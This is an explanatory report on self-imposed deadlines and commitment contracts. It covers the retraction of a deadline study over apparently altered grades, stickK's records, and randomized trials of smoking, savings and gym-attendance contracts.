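The 2001 draft can be used to test which set of grades came first. The comparison between the two sections gave a t-statistic (the size of a difference relative to its likely random error) of 2.92 in the draft and 3.03 in the published paper. The grades calculated by the rule give 2.92, while the grades in the file give 3.03. The draft therefore seems to rest on the unaltered grades, which would mean that the changes came after the paper went to the journal. The draft also didn't contain the finding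 about spreading out deadlines. Wertenbroch still had the journal's letters from 2001, which showed that a reviewer, supported by the editor, had asked for evidence of this kind.

A gap between the two sections was already in the draft, so these 13 changes did not create it. But even if the remaining grades are genuine, the gap is weak evidence for deadlines. Bisin and Hyndman had pointed out that it was significant for overall course grades but not for the three papers the deadlines applied to.

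### The retraction

The bloggers sent their drafts to both authors and the journal's editor on July 20, 2026, and within days Wertenbroch asked for a retraction. His statement said that he had never had the data behind the published studies, that the evidence of tampering was convincing, and that "much or all of the data" were false. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, acknowledged "serious anomalies" but wrote that he could not answer the questions about them from his records or memory. In a video on August 31, he said that the data could not be trusted and that he wasn't sure how this had happened.

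Both authors agreed to the retraction, according to Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation*. The journal said it could not confirm that the data were authentic and complete, and that it no longer had confidence in the findings. These grounds are narrower than Data Colada's conclusion, and the retraction does not establish who altered the data. Ariely's university, Duke, had not said by September 2 whether it would investigate, Ethier (2026) reported in *Data Colada Accuses Duke’s Dan Ariely Of Tampering With Data*.

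### Why people may want deadlines that don't help

The answer to the first of the three questions, whether people will set themselves binding deadlines, is still yes. In the replication, about nine in ten participants who could set their own deadlines chose binding ones, on average about 12, 8 and 4 days before the end. Wertenbroch says in his statement that the replication supports the demand for costly deadlines, but that the paper's findings about their benefits are invalid.

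The share of people who want binding deadlines is probably lower than nine in ten. The penalty was only $2 a day, nobody could end up losing money, and some participants may have felt expected to enter a date. In Bisin and Hyndman's three-list experiment, where missing a deadline meant losing $15, between 33% and 62% of students set one for the first list, depending on the session. Those students don't seem to have used deadlines merely as reminders. In a later session, 6 of 16 students set at least one deadline when no reminders were available. When the researchers offered daily email reminders, 31 of 39 set at least one.

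In theory, deadlines can help people who have several things to do. Herweg and Müller (2008), in *Performance of Procrastinators*, modelled someone for whom each extra hour of work in the same period is harder than the one before. This person does best by spreading the work out, but present bias leads them to leave too much until the end. A deadline partway through corrects this.

Suppose a student has two weeks to do two tasks, and each brings a benefit of 10 after the two weeks. Doing one task in a week takes effort of 4, but doing both in the same week takes 9.5. The student's β is 0.7 and δ is 1. In the first week, the student values doing one task each week at 0.7 × (20 − 4) − 4 = 7.2 and leaving both until the second week at 0.7 × (20 − 9.5) = 7.35, so the student waits. A deadline for the first task at the end of the first week makes the student do one task each week, which reduces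 the total effort from 9.5 to 8.

That example assumes both weeks are equally good for working. In Bisin and Hyndman's model, the burden of doing a task changes from day to day, and a sensible person waits until it is low enough. A deadline takes away the chance to wait for a better day, even for a present-biased person whom the deadline otherwise helps.

Now suppose the student has exams in the first week, and doing a task then would take effort worth 12. Without a deadline, the student does both tasks in the second week and gains 20 − 9.5 = 10.5. With a deadline after which the first task earns nothing, the student does only the second task and gains 10 − 4 = 6. Compared with having no deadline, the student is better off by 1.5 if the first week is normal and worse off by 4.5 if it is bad, so the deadline is worth having only if the chance of a bad week is below 25%. If lateness instead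 carries a penalty worth 1, the student still starts on time in a normal week and loses only 1 in a bad one. The deadline is then worth having if the chance of a bad week is below 60%.

This may partly explain why the all-or-nothing deadlines in the two earlier experiments seemed to lower completion, while the milder ones in the replication did no detectable harm. It doesn't explain why the milder ones did no good. People with several similar tasks may have little present bias for a deadline to correct, as Bisin and Hyndman estimated for their three lists. Or many participants may have given up because they found the texts tedious and the pay too low, which an earlier deadline wouldn't change.

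## Who signs a commitment contract, and does it help them?

People who sign a commitment contract set their own goal and the penalty, usually money, for missing it, whereas in the deadline experiments researchers chose the task and the fine. The best-known place to sign one is the website stickK. Dean Karlan, a Yale economist who had helped design the SEED account, founded it with the Yale law professor Ian Ayres and a business student, Jordan Goldberg. Its earliest public records date from October 2007.

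Karlan had already tried the idea on himself, according to stickK's *Our Story*. As a graduate student, he and a friend each staked half their annual income on losing 38 pounds. At first neither lost any weight, and each could see that the other was doing nothing, so they extended the deadline. They then added a clause that whoever tried to renegotiate would forfeit the bet, and both reached their targets. Under a later contract, the friend regained some weight and paid Karlan $15,000. Karlan took the money because no future contract would have worked if he had refused.

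### How stickK works

Under stickK's *Terms and Conditions of Commitment Contract*, last updated in June 2024, users describe a goal, choose how long the contract runs and regularly report success or failure. They can name a referee, whose report of failure overrides their report of success. If they have staked money and they fail, or don't report in time, the company charges their card. They can cancel only with a form signed by a doctor. Users must declare that their stakes total less than 10% of their annual income, which would have ruled out Karlan's bet. They can also stake nothing, which makes the contract a soft commitment rather than a hard one.

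For years, stickK users could direct lost stakes to a friend, a charity or an "anti-charity", an organisation whose views they oppose. The *FAQ* gives the George W. Bush and Bill Clinton presidential libraries as examples, depending on the user's politics. An anti-charity makes failure more painful because the user can't take comfort in having helped a good cause.

stickK was still in business in March 2026, when Hartmann and Cameron.K (2026), in *Launching Euzoia*, listed it among the existing services. But the 2024 terms ended the friend and charity options for new contracts. Lost money now goes either to stickK itself or to an anti-charity, after stickK has kept half. The company also dropped its $5 fee for creating a contract with stakes, so what it earns from these contracts now comes from users who fail.

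### What the site's records show

*Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Jangra, Shah and Kumaraguru, 2024) examines stickK's public records up to August 2023. The records include 397,456 contracts with a total of $35.6 million at stake, but only 29% of the contracts staked any money and only 19% had an outside referee.

*Sticky Goals* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) examined 75,828 finished contracts from 2013 to 2018. About two-thirds of the sampled goals concerned health and fitness. The average success rate was 79.9% for contracts with money at stake and 9.8% for those without. *Choosing more aggressive commitment contracts for others than for the self* (Brimhall, Tannenbaum and VanEpps, 2023) found a similar gap of 60 percentage points in 17,654 stickK contracts.

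These gaps don't show that stakes cause success, because users choose whether to stake money. Someone who bets $100 on going to the gym is probably more determined than someone who bets nothing, or has picked an easier goal. In Lee and colleagues' data, 67% of the contracts with money at stake also had no outside referee, so users could avoid paying by falsely reporting success. Success rates with money at stake were about the same whether the referee was a friend or the user, which is some evidence against widespread lying, unless the friends were lenient.

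Missed reports may matter even more, because stickK counts them as failures and only users with a stake lose money when they forget to report. If both groups actually met their goals in 80% of weeks, but users with stakes always reported and the others reported one week in eight, their recorded success rates would be 80% and 10%. That is almost exactly the gap that Lee and colleagues found. The median success rate among users without stakes was zero, which could be because many stopped reporting, but nobody knows how often that happened.

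The gap was smaller in a study of body weight. *Online commitment contracts for weight loss* (Thompson, Mazza and Azar, 2014) analysed 5,024 stickK users who reported their weight each week. Those who staked nothing lost an average of 3.4% of their weight. Those who staked money lost 6.3% if the forfeit would go to a friend, 6.8% if to a charity and 7.7% if to an anti-charity. These users, too, chose their own stakes and reported their own results.

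Lee and colleagues also found the highest success rate, 87%, among users who chose an anti-charity, compared with about 76% for charities and 77% for friends, though the most motivated users may choose the harshest penalty. More than half of stickK's contracts with stakes name an anti-charity, but few people elsewhere seem to want one. When Brimhall and colleagues gave people a tedious task in which each mistake lost them money, only 4% chose to send their own losses to an organisation they opposed, compared with 33% when choosing for somebody else. In further experiments, people expected anti-charities to work better on others than on themselves.

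On the general page of its *FAQ*, stickK claims that its method can raise people's chances of success "by up to 3x" and, further down, that commitment contracts can "more than quintuple" them. It credits academic research but names no study for either figure. The raw records would give an even larger multiple, about eight, for the reasons just given. A fair test has to offer contracts to people at random, and two of the people behind stickK helped to run such a test.

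### A contract to stop smoking

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a contract called CARES with the same Philippine bank that had offered SEED, and reported the results in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. They disclosed that Karlan was president of stickK at the time and Zinman was on its research advisory board. The bank's marketers approached 2,000 smokers in the street and offered the contract to 781 of them, chosen at random. Smokers who signed put at least 50 pesos (about $1) into an account that paid no interest. For six months they could add money but not withdraw it, and most could have a collector pick up deposits each week. They then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned all their money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

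Only 83 people, or 11%, signed. By the end they had put in about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in those six months. Fifty-four of the 83 failed the test and lost their money.

The more important test was a surprise one at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake. The offer had raised the pass rate by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on what one assumes about the 42% of the 2,000 people who had no test result. Either way, people offered CARES were about 1.4 times as likely to pass as the control group, but the difference was only marginally significant.

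The success rates differ by close to stickK's threefold figure only when those who signed are compared with the control group. Of the 83 who signed, 21 (25%) passed at twelve months, compared with 8.9% of the control group if everyone without a result is counted as still smoking. This comparison is unfair because the signers were more eager to quit to begin with. Among them, 74% had predicted that they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who turned the contract down.

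The effect on signers also shrinks when it is averaged over everyone offered the contract. If the signers would otherwise have quit at the control group's rate, about 7 of the 21 signers who passed would have done so anyway, leaving 14 extra non-smokers. That is a gain of 17 percentage points among the 83 signers, but only 1.8 points among the 781 people offered the contract.

It is also less than the 3.4 points that Giné and colleagues estimated. An effect of that size would mean about 27 extra non-smokers, which is more than the total number of signers who passed. In the largest wave of the experiment, about two-thirds of the gap came from people who had refused the contract, 10.7% of whom passed, compared with 8.5% of the control group. Giné and colleagues suggest that just hearing about the contract might have encouraged people to quit, but the difference could also be due to chance.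 CARES probably helped some of its signers, but the headline estimate does not isolate the contract's effect on them.

### Deposits against rewards

If people are reluctant to risk their own money, an employer or insurer could pay them to quit smoking instead. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) compared rewards with deposits among 2,538 employees of the American pharmacy company CVS Caremark and their relatives and friends. Some participants could earn rewards of about $800 for quitting. Others had to deposit $150, which they would get back with $650 in rewards if they quit. A comparison group got only the usual help. The researchers used saliva tests to check who had stayed off cigarettes for six months.

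| | Rewards | Deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 90.0% | 13.7% |
| Quit for six months, among those who accepted | 17.1% | 52.3% |
| Quit for six months, among everyone offered | 15.7% | 10.2% |

In the deposit groups, 10.2% of people quit smoking, compared with 6.0% of those given only the usual help. Deposits therefore helped somewhat overall, but rewards helped more because far more people accepted them. About 7 of the 10.2 percentage points came from the small minority who paid the deposit.

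The 35-point gap between those who accepted deposits and those who accepted rewards has the same weakness as the gap in stickK's records, since the people willing to put down $150 were unusually determined. But the researchers could correct for it here because they had assigned the offers at random, so the reward groups contained about the same share of people who would have paid a deposit if asked. They estimated that deposits raised the quit rate among such people by 13.2 points compared with rewards, with a margin of error from 3.1 to 22.8. Deposits therefore seem to work better than rewards for people who will accept them, but most of the 35-point gap came from differences in who accepted.

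The benefit of deposits didn't clearly last. Six months after the payments ended, only the groups offered rewards were still doing significantly better than those given usual help.

Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, tried to combine the two approaches on stickK's platform. Their 311 participants were smokers in Connecticut on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. Some could earn up to $300 over two months, mostly for quitting. The researchers asked 59 of them at the start whether they would lock up any future earnings in a deposit contract, and 26 (44%) agreed. People in another group could decide only after they had earned the money. Six qualified, and none signed. Present bias would predict this, although six people are too few to prove much.

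The trial found no detectable effect on smoking. It recruited about a fifth of the people it needed, and so few participants quit that most of the contracts signed in advance never held any money. The evidence for paying people to quit is much broader. *Vaping cessation interventions* (2026), a review of trials, cites an analysis of 33 studies as high-certainty evidence that financial incentives help people quit smoking in the long term. It also cites a 2024 trial of 320 people on low incomes in which rewards made no significant difference.

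### Signing the wrong contract

A contract can raise the average result even if most of the people who sign it fail. John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, recruited 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines and helped each one plan how to save for a coming expense. She offered half of them an account that made the plan binding. Those who accepted had to make fixed, regular deposits, and if they stopped, they paid charity a penalty they had set themselves. She offered another quarter an account like SEED, which locked up savings but required no further deposits.

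Of the people offered the account with fixed deposits, 27% opened it. By their goal date, the offer had raised average bank savings by 585 pesos (about $14), roughly four times the effect of the SEED-like account. Yet 55% of those who opened the fixed-deposit account defaulted and lost 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

John argues that these people were partially naive and chose penalties too weak to hold them. Four-fifths had picked the lowest penalty allowed. Almost everyone either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. If bad luck had caused the defaults, they would have been spread throughout the plan. People whose survey answers suggested both present bias and an awareness of temptation were less likely to sign, and less likely to default if they did. This finding fits her explanation well, but it relies on a new survey measure of self-awareness. She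 also found some support for other causes, such as overoptimism about income and conflict within the household.

In CARES, similarly, smokers who failed the test had deposited 277 pesos on average, while those who passed had deposited 1,080. But the small deposits may have been a result of failing as much as a cause, because someone who has started smoking again has a strong reason to stop depositing.

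### Signing for no good reason

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) raise a more basic doubt about whether people who sign are trying to control themselves at all. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so the usual reason to choose it is to make oneself go. For the 8-visit target, 64% chose it, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16.

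The researchers then offered the reverse, a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only for going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% chose the conditional offer, although hardly anyone should want help to exercise less. People who accepted a contract to go more were also more likely to accept one to go less. Carrera and colleagues found that neither confusion between the two offers nor inattention explained the result. They think that many people misjudge what such an offer is worth to them, and that some may feel pressure to say yes.

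The researchers showed some members how often they had gone in the past and told them that members tend to overestimate their future visits. These members were less likely to accept a contract to go more, perhaps because they now saw a greater risk of losing the $80. This matches John's finding that more self-aware people were less likely to sign.

Members randomly given the 12-visit contract made about 3.5 more visits over the four weeks than they would have without it. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose the contracts were worse off on average, by between $8 and $19 depending on the target. Many missed the target and lost the $80, while others put off going and then crammed in visits at the end. The loss estimates come from a beta-delta model fitted to the data, so they are less certain than the attendance figures. In the model, a payment for each visit does more good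 than a contract that produces the same increase in attendance.

### Evidence of informed demand

The same experiment suggests that people are somewhat aware of their present bias. Someone who expects to go to the gym eight times should value an extra $1 per visit at $8. On average, members valued such payments at more than that, which implies that they wanted the incentive to make them go. They were willing to give up between $1.78 and $3.00 for each extra visit it would produce. But the members who valued this most were no more likely than others to sign a commitment contract. By the model's estimates, members' β averaged 0.55, while they believed it was 0.84 on average.

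Other studies support commitment contracts more directly. In CARES, 66% of signers already tried to avoid places that made them want to smoke, compared with 51% of those who refused, though the link was weaker once the researchers allowed for other differences. Brimhall and colleagues cite a workplace study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), which found that employees who used a commitment contract to meet performance targets outperformed those who didn't. Halpern, French and colleagues' follow-up to the CVS trial, *Reward- and Deposit-Based Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation*, found that deposits worked better than usual help among people who often failed to pay their bills, as well as among men and people with higher incomes. Deposits may therefore help some of the people who struggle most with follow-through.

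### Why so few people pay for commitment

Take-up seems to depend heavily on whose money is at risk. When smokers had to put up their own money, only 11% signed up for CARES and 13.7% agreed to deposits in the CVS trial. John's account attracted 27%, but the usual penalty was only about a day's wage. When the money came from the researchers, or people hadn't earned it yet, take-up was 44% in Connecticut and up to 64% at the gym. The comparison is rough because these studies differ in many other ways. Still, high take-up of a contract that costs nothing to enter is weak evidence of how many people would pay for one.

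Economic theory predicts low take-up, as Carrera and colleagues note, citing Laibson (2015). People who face an uncertain future value flexibility, and people who underestimate their present bias see little reason to give it up. Suppose a contract puts $100 at stake and raises a person's chance of reaching a goal from 40% to 80%. They still have a 20% chance of losing the $100, so the contract costs $20 on average. For a gain of 40 percentage points, that is worth paying only if they value reaching the goal at more than $50. Now suppose they wrongly believe their chance without the contract is already 75%. They see a gain of only 5 percentage points for the same $20, and would sign only if they valued the goal at more than $400.
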